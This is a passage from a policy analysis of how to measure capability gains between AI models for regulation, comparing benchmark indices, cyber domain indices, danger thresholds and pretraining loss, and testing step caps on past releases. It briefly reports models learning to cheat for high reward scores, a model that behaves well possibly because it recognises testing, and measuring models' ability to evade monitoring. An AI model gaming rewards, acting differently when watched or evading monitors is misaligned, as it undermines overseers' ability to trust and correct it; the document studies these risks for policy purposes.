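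That is reassuring only about knowledge. Making a dangerous organism takes laboratory work in which procedures fail for reasons that textbooks don't list. A model could become much better at diagnosing those failures from a photograph or a description without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly. Both a general index and WMDP would miss that improvement.

### Why few public tests of dangerous skills exist

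A good test of a dangerous skill can be dangerous because its questions show which steps in making a weapon are difficult, and its answers show how to get past them. The P in WMDP stands for "proxy" because its questions cover related knowledge instead of the most sensitive details. Cyberattack skills are easier to test because designers can use flaws that software companies have already fixed, and a computer can check whether an exploit worked. Checking a biological protocol may take weeks in a laboratory, and some protocols are too dangerous to check at all.

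Many of the existing tests are private. Epoch AI read several scores for its Cyber ECI off AISI's published charts and took others from OpenAI's system cards. The security company XBOW supplied results from an internal test, but Epoch AI could not confirm further details about how it worked.

The developers also counted success differently. Some scores in the index are for a single attempt, while others count a success if any of 8, 12 or 16 attempts works. This matters little when two models took the same test under the same rule, but otherwise it limits what an outsider can conclude.

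Restricted access makes outside testing even harder. Ordinary users could not run Mythos Preview, and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such restrictions are sensible for a model that can attack real systems, but they also leave the most dangerous models with the fewest independent scores.

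### Domain indices

The most direct remedy is to cap a domain index, such as Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. Epoch AI now computes this index by adding 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set and fitting them all together. It then holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates every model's ability from its cyber scores alone. A model with a general ECI of 160 and a Cyber ECI of 165 would do as well on cyber tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 165.

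An index is also safer than a single test from the same field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was only where the closed frontier had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Yet GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known software flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym essentially saturated, and anyone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that an open-weight model had overtaken the best American ones.

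The main drawback of a domain index is its larger margin of error. If a general index with 40 tests has a margin of 2.5 points either way, a domain index with 5 equally informative tests would have a margin of about 7 points, assuming independent errors. A cap of 5 points would be smaller than the uncertainty about a single score. Epoch AI publishes a domain score only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's tests, but two tests are very little evidence for delaying a model.

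Epoch AI's domain scores also use a scale that makes every domain appear to improve at the same overall pace as the general ECI. The joint fit gives each model one ability for all tests. If cyber scores have risen twice as fast as the rest for years, the fit gives the cyber tests steeper slopes, and each Cyber ECI point represents a larger gain in log-odds. The index can still show that one model jumped ahead of the others, but not that the whole field is speeding up. A legal cap of 5 Cyber ECI points could therefore permit a much larger rise in successful attacks than a cap of 5 general points would suggest. A regulator could avoid this by writing the cap in log-odds on named cyber tests, but would have to revise it whenever those tests saturate.

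### A cap on the largest domain gain

A law could require a separate measurement of the step between two models in each dangerous domain, and apply if any of these steps exceeds the cap. A gain in hacking above the cap would then trigger the law even if the average across domains barely rose or the new model was worse at chemistry. The EU's Code of Practice already compares models risk by risk in roughly this way.

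However, every added domain is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a new model's true step is 3 points in each of ten domains, the cap is 5 points, and the error in each measured step has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In any one domain, the measured step exceeds the cap 9% of the time. If the errors are independent, the measured step exceeds the cap in at least one domain 62% of the time, even though the model complies in all ten.

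Raising the cap on each domain to 6.5 points brings the overall false alarm rate back to 9%, but it lets through a true 6-point jump in hacking about 63% of the time. Real domain indices would probably have larger errors than this example assumes, which would make both problems worse.

It helps to include only domains with a clear path to serious harm, perhaps cyberattack, biology, chemistry and automated AI research. A first alarm could also lead to a second, larger test instead of an immediate wait, which keeps the original cap and spends money on the doubtful cases. Somebody still has to decide where one domain ends. If finding flaws and writing exploits count as one domain, averaging again dilutes a jump in either.

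### Alarms for unexpected scores

Checking residuals, the gaps between a model's actual and expected test scores, would take fewer resources, and a regulator could add this check to a general index. The regulator would fix the difficulty and slope of each test before a new model arrives, estimate the model's general ability, and look for tests on which it does much better than expected. If the difficulty and slope were instead re-estimated with the new results, several new models with the same unusual strength could make the tests appear to have been easier, or their slopes steeper, all along.

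Ordinary noise must not set off the alarm too often. If a test's typical error is 10 points, an alarm set at two standard deviations would go off when a model scored at least 20 points above expectation. With 41 tests and independent errors, this would happen for about 60% of models with no special strength. Setting the alarm at three standard deviations would reduce that to about 5%, but a model expected to score 50% on a hacking test could then score 79% without setting it off.

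Residual alarms also cannot detect dangers that the index does not test, which currently include most aspects of cyberattack. They also don't trigger if a model improves equally in everything, so they can supplement a general cap but not replace it. And they could have missed Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain of more than 2 log-odds units in hacking. If K3 was well below expectation at hacking and K3.1 Pro only reached it, the newer model's residual would be near zero. An alarm based on the change in the residual from the reference model would have detected the gain.

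### Absolute danger thresholds

Companies mostly use their safety frameworks to judge whether a model can do something dangerous, regardless of what its predecessor could do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies set the thresholds at which a model's cyber capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. It acknowledges that setting these thresholds and judging whether a model has crossed them can be difficult.

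Unlike a limit on step size, a threshold needs no reference model or interval scale, because the regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below it. It also stops a developer from reaching a dangerous level through many small, permitted steps.

But it can take many tests to tell which side of a line a model is on. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. Those ten failures do not show that a model is safely below the line, because a model that succeeds in 25% of attempts would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time.

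A threshold also gives no warning if one model is well below it and the next is far above it. A step cap can help by limiting how far a developer can go between assessments. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two by allowing the company to restrict further training of a model just short of a danger threshold. The permitted step should shrink as a model approaches the threshold, which a single fixed cap cannot do.

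Near a threshold, a small gain can matter. An automated attack might cost \$500 per attempt and bring in \$10,000 when it succeeds. At a success rate of 4%, the average attempt brings in \$400, so the attacker loses \$100. At 6%, it brings in \$600, and the \$100 profit gives the attacker a reason to repeat the attack thousands of times. On the index with 50 tests, the rise from 4% to 6% would add less than 0.02 units.

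Costs of this size are realistic. Bogaart and colleagues report an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about \$1,000 each. The model worked backwards from published fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome, but they thought better prompting or a stronger model might succeed. A next model that could do this would put Chrome's users at risk, even if it scored only slightly higher on a general index.

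## Pretraining loss as a rival unit, and proposals to combine measures

Benchmarks measure only what someone has thought to test. Measuring pretraining loss requires only text the model has not seen, with no questions to write or answers to mark. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to set common limits on AI development. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss figures and argued that a limit needs other measures as well.

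### How loss is calculated

In pretraining, a model works through a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Pretraining loss is the average of these values over a test text. Suppose the test text has only four tokens:

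| Probability assigned to the actual token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (−ln p) | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The average loss is 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, and measures it on its internal source code.

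GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, the geometric mean probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Loss saturates later than benchmark scores because it changes whenever the probability of the correct token changes. If that probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the loss on the token falls by 0.69, even though the model's best guess is probably still wrong. A rise from 90% to 95% lowers the loss by 0.05, even though the best guess was already right. Loss has a minimum, since no model can reliably predict an arbitrary file name, but OpenAI's figures were still falling fast in 2026.

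### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki's case for pretraining loss depends on the claim that surprising capabilities mainly emerge when models get better at compressing text, which amounts to predicting it better (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Loss would then be a shared measure of general intelligence, however much of the development work AI does. It could also serve as a warning of abilities that nobody tests for yet, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the debate, lists the last two points among Pachocki's reasons.

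The proposal is for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

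Such a limit is a fixed ceiling, so it needs no reference model. But somebody still has to choose the size of the step from one ceiling to the next.

Pachocki's post names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- **Comparison across companies.** Developers measure loss on different texts and divide text into tokens differently.
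- **Detachment from actionable evaluations.** A loss of 0.70 does not tell a safety team whether a model can break into a bank.
- **Advances outside pretraining.** Reinforcement learning and better tools can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss.
- **An unknown floor.** Nobody knows how low the loss on a given text can go.

The way a model divides text into tokens can by itself change its loss per token substantially. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70. The second model would seem to have reached Pachocki's window while the first was still level with GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in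 the passage would solve this particular problem.

### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI released the losses of 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham (2026), writing for METR, fitted a line with one bend to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

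That model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach the window of 0.68 to 0.70 in another two and a half to four months. At the old rate, it would take about one and a half to two and a half years. So whether a first limit in that window would matter soon depends largely on the choice of trend.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the acceleration at 4 to 10 times, depending on the fit. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts the artefact but worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That could distort the early part of the curve, but it is a poor explanation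 for a bend two years later.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing power that it already had. The steep section would then be a period of catching up, and the rate would fall once the backlog ran out. gw does not claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the explanation to beat. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, at 0.761, the average fall was about 0.04 a year, much closer to the old rate than to the new one.

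According to Techkoll, the capability indices (the ECI and METR's MCI) showed no matching change in trend in early 2026. Epoch AI found that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024. That was in the middle of a period when OpenAI's loss hardly moved; Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss. A regulator watching loss would have seen a long pause and then a sudden acceleration in 2026, two years later than a regulator watching the ECI.

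On 5 December three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a way to reconcile the two measures. Models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same, and the ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens freely. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from lower loss in some years and mostly from better use of output tokens in others, and the indices would reflect the combined effect. METR published this as a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and it remains a hypothesis.

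### Similar losses with very different abilities

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The most easily documented is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 gives these pairs of loss and AECI, Anthropic's internal index:

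| Model | Test text | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's code | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI's code | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's code | 0.876 | 137 |

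oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives matching figures, mostly rounded, and adds that the two companies' losses are not comparable with each other because each company uses its own code. Comparisons within a company are safer.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A limit that prohibited losses below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3. A limit on loss would have registered no step among the three Sonnet models, although the index rose by more than 10 points.

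Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole 22-point rise, because o3 also reasons at length when it answers. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gain from that reasoning either, since, as Pachocki acknowledges in his post, chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. How much each contributed matters little to a regulator, because a developer can add both kinds of improvement to a model without changing its pretraining loss.

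Loss and the index tend to move together over several years. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and it appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds this change less clear than the one in OpenAI's loss. The relationship is loose for single steps. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points, while from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.006 and the AECI rose by only 2.0. Even allowing for rounding, no fixed conversion rate would turn a cap in one unit into a cap in the other.

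Kaplan still considers loss a much better guide to capability than training compute, which several laws use to decide what models they cover. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws.

### How developers would respond to a loss limit

Kaplan's other two objections, as 凤凰网 reports them, concern incentives. A developer can make pretraining loss look worse without making the finished model worse, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training, adding a second training objective, or leaving the test text in a format the model rarely sees. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing. Kaplan argues that lowering a composite index would require a developer to damage its product or lie, and an audit is more likely to expose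 a lie.

That understates how easily a developer can lower an index score by testing its model badly. Kaplan's comparison is more convincing if outside evaluators choose the test conditions. Proper testing can raise the index score again, but it would not always reverse a change made to the model's loss during training.

The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards heavy reinforcement learning. A company that could not improve its pretrained model would take a smaller, cheaper one and train it much harder on tasks with rewards. It might also slip ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage. Kaplan thinks this route could be more dangerous, because a model under intense optimization exploits any mistake in its reward. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed one can teach a model to pursue high scores by cheating.

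As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits (lower is better) were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, and Kaplan acknowledges that this may partly explain its good behaviour.

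Even without that complication, the comparison does not test the effect of a loss limit, because it varies the pretrained model, while the concern is how much reinforcement learning follows pretraining. A direct test would compare a small model after heavy reinforcement learning with a larger model after light reinforcement learning, at about the same final capability.

Better pretraining also creates a safety risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. This is one of Pachocki's reasons for wanting a limit. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too, and thinks it would be riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted. Neither side has measured the two risks on a common scale.

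### The measures Kaplan would combine

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track several other things beside it:

- the overall capability of trained models, on an index such as the ECI
- the ability to evade monitoring, in targeted internal tests
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved in it

Embedded outside evaluators would check the results and test unreleased models directly, and a waiting period after training would give them time. According to oaoage, Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others, and Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

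The research measures describe a company, unlike loss and the index, which describe a model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates its computing power. These measures could show that self-improvement was under way even if each new model was only slightly better than the last. But they cannot show whether a particular model is too large a step, and some of the evidence would exist only after the company had started using the model.

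A law would also need a rule for combining the measures. If exceeding any one limit were a breach, GPT-4.5 would be in breach under the loss limit in the earlier example, and o3 under a suitable limit on the index. However, each measure added to this rule would bring more false alarms. If a breach required exceeding all the limits, o3 would be permitted because its loss was not low enough. A weighted average seems the worst choice for a safety rule, because a developer could offset a large gain in evading monitors with a small gain elsewhere.

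### The AI Futures Project's assessment

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI.

They agree with Kaplan that developers could manipulate loss. Their extreme example is a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that, but a milder trick could still raise the loss substantially. If a developer trained a model to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of its usual 50%, the model's average loss would rise by 0.13, almost enough to cancel the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

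Auditors could read the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to recover what the developer had hidden. Cases where nobody is clearly cheating are harder. A company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, or adopt an unusual tokenizer, for its own reasons.

They worry more about what they call overhang. A limit on loss does not stop researchers from discovering better training methods, so these would accumulate unused. Somebody could steal or leak them, and if the limit were lifted or a company broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to where it would have been. OpenAI's curve may already show such a jump. If gw is right, two years of delayed pretraining work produced a sevenfold acceleration when the obstacles went away.

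Other restrictions have the same weakness. A cap on research computing leaves a company with computers it can switch back to capabilities work, and a delay on using new models leaves it with stronger models it has not yet used. Larsen and colleagues would extend the loss limit to progress in pretraining methods, which would reduce the backlog but require far more intrusive supervision.

They also think it plausible that an existing pretrained model could, with enough post-training, become a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. So a lasting slowdown would need to cover more than pretraining.

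They support the limit anyway. They argue that it would delay capabilities, and that a delay is harmful only if the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time does good. Egregious manipulation would probably be noticed, and the companies could then improve the standard. They think the neglect of reinforcement learning can be fixed later, whereas Kaplan expects it to lead researchers to work on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining. Whether a limit on loss alone does good depends heavily on how much riskier that diverted research is.

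### Loss and a composite index as legal units

| Requirement | Pretraining loss | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable before use | Yes, even for a half-trained checkpoint, but it misses gains from later training | Only when the checkpoint can take enough suitable tests |
| Comparable across companies and years | Possible with a shared text and loss per byte | Possible with shared tests, which need replacing as they saturate |
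| Equal steps for equal amounts | Equal in prediction, with no known conversion to capability | Equal in log-odds on the benchmarks, if the equation is right |
| Tied to the dangers behind the rule | Only indirectly, though it may warn of untested abilities | Only if the tests include dangerous skills |
| Hard to manipulate | No, because raising it costs the developer little | Harder, if outsiders control the tests |

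Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test text for all the leading companies. The text would have to stay private. It should also cover more than code, because a company that trains heavily on code could otherwise record a large fall in loss while improving little at anything else.

Loss is attractive as a measure of equal steps because a fall of 0.1 multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.1 at any starting level. How such a fall affects capability is unclear. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, which makes improvements harder to interpret. OpenAI's latest internal model had a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the lowest possible loss on that text is 0.60, this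 removed 18% of the remaining avoidable loss, but if it is 0.70, it removed nearly half.

Loss is therefore better suited to triggering tests than to deciding whether a model must wait. A law could require a developer to report the loss when pretraining ends, and to arrange full outside testing if it had fallen by more than a set amount. Results on the index and on tests of dangerous skills would then determine whether the model had to wait. To cover a model like o3, the law would also have to require testing after any substantial reinforcement learning, even if the loss had not changed.

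## A step cap tested on past model releases

One way to test a step cap is to apply it to models that already exist. This section uses Epoch AI's September 2026 table because it covers all the main developers, gives release dates and 90% ranges, and comes from a single version of the index. The scores below are Epoch AI's, but the steps, their ranges and the verdicts are original calculations.

### Anthropic's releases under a 5-point cap

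Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Anthropic released eleven models that each beat the company's previous best score. The table shows each model's gain over that previous best.

| New model | Released | ECI | Step | 90% range of the step | Best estimate, 5-point cap | Whole range, 5-point cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.49 | 1.1 to 7.9 | Pass | Undecided |
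| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | Oct. 2024 | 134.3 | 4.29 | −0.2 to 8.7 | Pass | Undecided |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb. 2025 | 141.8 | 7.51 | 2.6 to 12.1 | Fail | Undecided |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | 1.22 | −1.3 to 3.8 | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug. 2025 | 144.4 | 1.42 | −1.2 to 4.2 | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept. 2025 | 146.9 | 2.49 | 0.0 to 5.0 | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov. 2025 | 150.0 | 3.04 | 0.7 to 6.2 | Pass | Undecided |
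| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb. 2026 | 155.0 | 5.01 | 1.8 to 7.5 | Fail | Undecided |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr. 2026 | 155.9 | 0.95 | −1.5 to 3.4 | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.80 | −1.0 to 4.5 | Pass | Pass |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 4.75 | 1.0 to 8.6 | Pass | Undecided |

The ranges treat the errors in the two models' scores as independent, so they are probably somewhat too wide.

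On the best estimates, the 5-point cap blocks only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which exceeds it by 2.5 points, and Opus 4.6, which exceeds it by 0.01 points. If a step's whole uncertainty range has to lie on one side of the cap, five models pass, six are undecided and none fails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is undecided because its step, estimated at 7.5 points, could have been smaller than 5. Sonnet 4.5 passes narrowly, with a range that ends at 4.996 points.

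The table measures each model as if Anthropic had released all the earlier ones, but a cap that blocked a model would change the steps after it. If the cap had blocked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reference model for Opus 4 would have been the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 would then have been 8.7 points ahead, so the cap would have blocked it too, and the gap would have grown with each later model. Anthropic could have resumed releases only with a weaker model, one scoring 139.3 or below. A waiting period avoids this problem because a model can become the next reference model once its wait is over.

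### Other caps and the industry frontier

The same test can be applied to the whole industry, where each step is the new record minus the old one, whoever held it. After GPT-4 in March 2023, 17 releases in the table set a new record, the last being Fable 5. The "upper end" column counts the models whose range extends above the cap.

| Releases tested | Cap | Blocked on the best estimate | Blocked on the upper end | Range includes the cap |
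|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (11) | 3 points | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| Anthropic (11) | 5 points | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Anthropic (11) | 8 points | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Industry records (17) | 3 points | 3 | 16 | 15 |
| Industry records (17) | 5 points | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Industry records (17) | 8 points | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a 3-point cap, we cannot tell from the index whether any of Anthropic's steps exceeded the limit. An 8-point cap gives clear answers in most cases, but on the best estimates it would block none of the steps. A 5-point cap on industry records would block OpenAI's o1-mini (6.6 points) and o1 (6.0), the first reasoning models to set records. All the other record steps were 3.2 points or less, so this is a sensible result for a rule meant to catch unusual advances.

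The table stops in August 2026. Bogaart and colleagues give the next comparison that uses a single version of the index, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 5 points above the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Both scores are rounded, so the unrounded step could be anywhere from 4 to 6 points. On the best estimate, Fable 5.2 fails a 3-point cap and passes an 8-point one. Whether it passes a 5-point cap depends on decimals that the announcement does not give.

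Mixing versions would have changed the step to 8 points, the difference between 174 and Astra's 166 in Lee's earlier analysis.

The choice of index matters at least as much. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 therefore probably scores below 169, which would put Fable 5.2 more than 5 points ahead. On Anthropic's own AECI, Fable 5.2 was only 2.0 points ahead.

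### From step size to speed

A cap on the size of steps limits the speed of progress only if the law also sets a minimum time between them. If each step is at most c points and at least T days must pass between steps, the fastest average pace is

c × 365/T points a year

A cap of 5 points every 90 days allows about 20 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the record on the ECI rose by about 15.5 points a year after April 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. The cap would therefore not have slowed the average trend.

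To halve a trend of r points a year, the law needs c × 365/T = r/2. The interval is then T = 730c/r days. Here are the results for a trend of 15.5:

| Cap | Fastest pace with a 90-day interval | Interval that matches the trend | Interval that halves the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12 a year | 71 days | 142 days |
| 5 points | 20 a year | 118 days | 236 days |
| 8 points | 32 a year | 189 days | 378 days |

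Alternatively, the law could keep the 90-day interval and lower the cap to 1.9 points. That is the worse option, because the error in measuring a single step is often larger than 1.9 points. Longer intervals allow a cap large enough for the index to measure, but they also allow bigger jumps between one model and the next. A legislature that wants both small steps and a slow pace needs much better measurement.

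The halving interval depends on the trend, which is uncertain. For a 5-point cap, the interval is 203 days if the trend is 18 points a year and 281 days if it is 13. In its September analysis, Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which gives 261 days.

The two intervals would have set very different limits for Anthropic. Its eleven steps averaged 3.3 points every 76 days, or 15.8 points a year. A rule of 5 points every 90 days, starting from Claude 3 Opus, would have let the company reach 171.5 by the day it released Fable 5, which scored 162.5. With 236 days between steps, the limit that day would have been 141.5, a level Anthropic had reached more than 15 months earlier with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

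The formula assumes that intervals run one after another, but waiting periods of the kind Amodei proposed can overlap. Suppose a company finishes a model every 30 days and each one waits 90 days before it can help with research. After the first wait, a newly cleared model still arrives every 30 days. Each model starts helping 90 days later than it otherwise would, but the models can keep improving at the same pace unless researchers work more slowly without that help. To limit the pace, the law would have to forbid the next step until the previous wait had ended.

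### The developer's own best model or the industry's

The reference model should be the best earlier model, not the most recent one. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (162.5) and then the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 (155.9). Claude Opus 5 followed in July at 161.6. Measured from Sonnet 5, Opus 5 was a 5.7-point step and would have broken a 5-point cap, although Anthropic was already selling the slightly more capable Fable 5.

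It could be the developer's own best or the best from any company. For some releases, these give very different steps:

| Release | Above the developer's own best | Above the industry's best |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI, Sept. 2024) | +7.6 | +6.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, Feb. 2025) | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| Grok 3 (xAI, Apr. 2025) | +8.3 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, Nov. 2025) | +7.2 | +2.8 |
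| Muse Spark (Meta, Apr. 2026) | +19.5 | −6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026) | +6.3 | −5.2 |

A 5-point cap measured from the developer's own best blocks all six. Measured from the industry's best, it blocks only o1-mini.

The own-model version is hard on companies that are behind. Meta's previous model in the table, Llama 4 Maverick, was a year old and scored 133.0, so the rule would have limited Meta to 138 while its rivals were selling models above 155. This would protect the leaders from competition without keeping any new capability off the market. The rule also sets no limit for a newcomer such as Thinking Machines, which has no model in the table before July 2026, when its two Inkling models scored 148.7 and 150.2.

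There is still a safety argument for restricting companies that are catching up. A developer that jumps 19 points has not had the chance to learn from running the models in between, and a rival's experience with its own safeguards may not carry over. This matters most if the danger comes from the company's internal use of the model.

The industry version has a different weakness, because companies can take turns. If four developers may each go 5 points beyond the industry's best every 90 days, and they stagger their releases, the frontier can rise by 20 points in 90 days, or about 81 points a year. To prevent this, the rule would have to bar all developers from raising the record until 90 days after the last increase, whoever made it. One company's release would then delay its competitors' models, so each would have a strong reason to release first.

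A combined rule would permit a model that scored at most 5 points above its developer's previous best, or no higher than the best model that had already completed an outside assessment. If we assume that the previous industry record holders had been assessed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Muse Spark and Kimi K3 all pass. The rule blocks o1-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, which were both large steps for their developers and new industry records. It doesn't solve the problem of inexperienced followers, but it applies the 5-point limit only to models that exceed the best assessed one. It also limits how far companies can advance by taking turns, since each can go at most 5 points beyond its own best or match an assessed rival.

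### Splitting an advance into small releases

A developer can avoid a cap on single steps, perhaps easily, by releasing intermediate versions. For example, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026, with scores of 156.2 (Luna), 158.9 (Terra) and 161.1 (Sol). If a company's previous best was 156, a 3-point cap would block it from releasing Sol directly. But if it released Luna and Terra first, no step would exceed 2.7 points.

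Training regularly produces such versions. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed two pairs of models that shared a date on the AECI chart METR published in its study of Anthropic. dprkay infers that each pair is two checkpoints of the same model, 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. Each step of that size would stay within a 5-point cap, but three would add up to about 5 points.

Splitting a large advance into smaller releases does no harm if every intermediate model gets the full interval and a proper assessment, which is the purpose of a step cap, but it defeats the rule if the intermediate releases are a formality. A minimum interval between steps removes most of the benefit of splitting, because an advance split into three steps then takes three intervals. The law should also treat models released together as one step.

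Wang's rule handles small steps differently, by measuring each new model against the last one to complete a wait. Suppose Claude 3 Opus had completed a wait, the threshold was 5 points, and any wait began on the model's release date. With a 10-day wait, five of Anthropic's eleven later models would have had to wait: the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. If each model were compared with its predecessor instead, only two would have had to wait. Under Wang's rule with a 90-day wait, the number rises to seven, because some models were released before an earlier one had finished its wait and become the reference.

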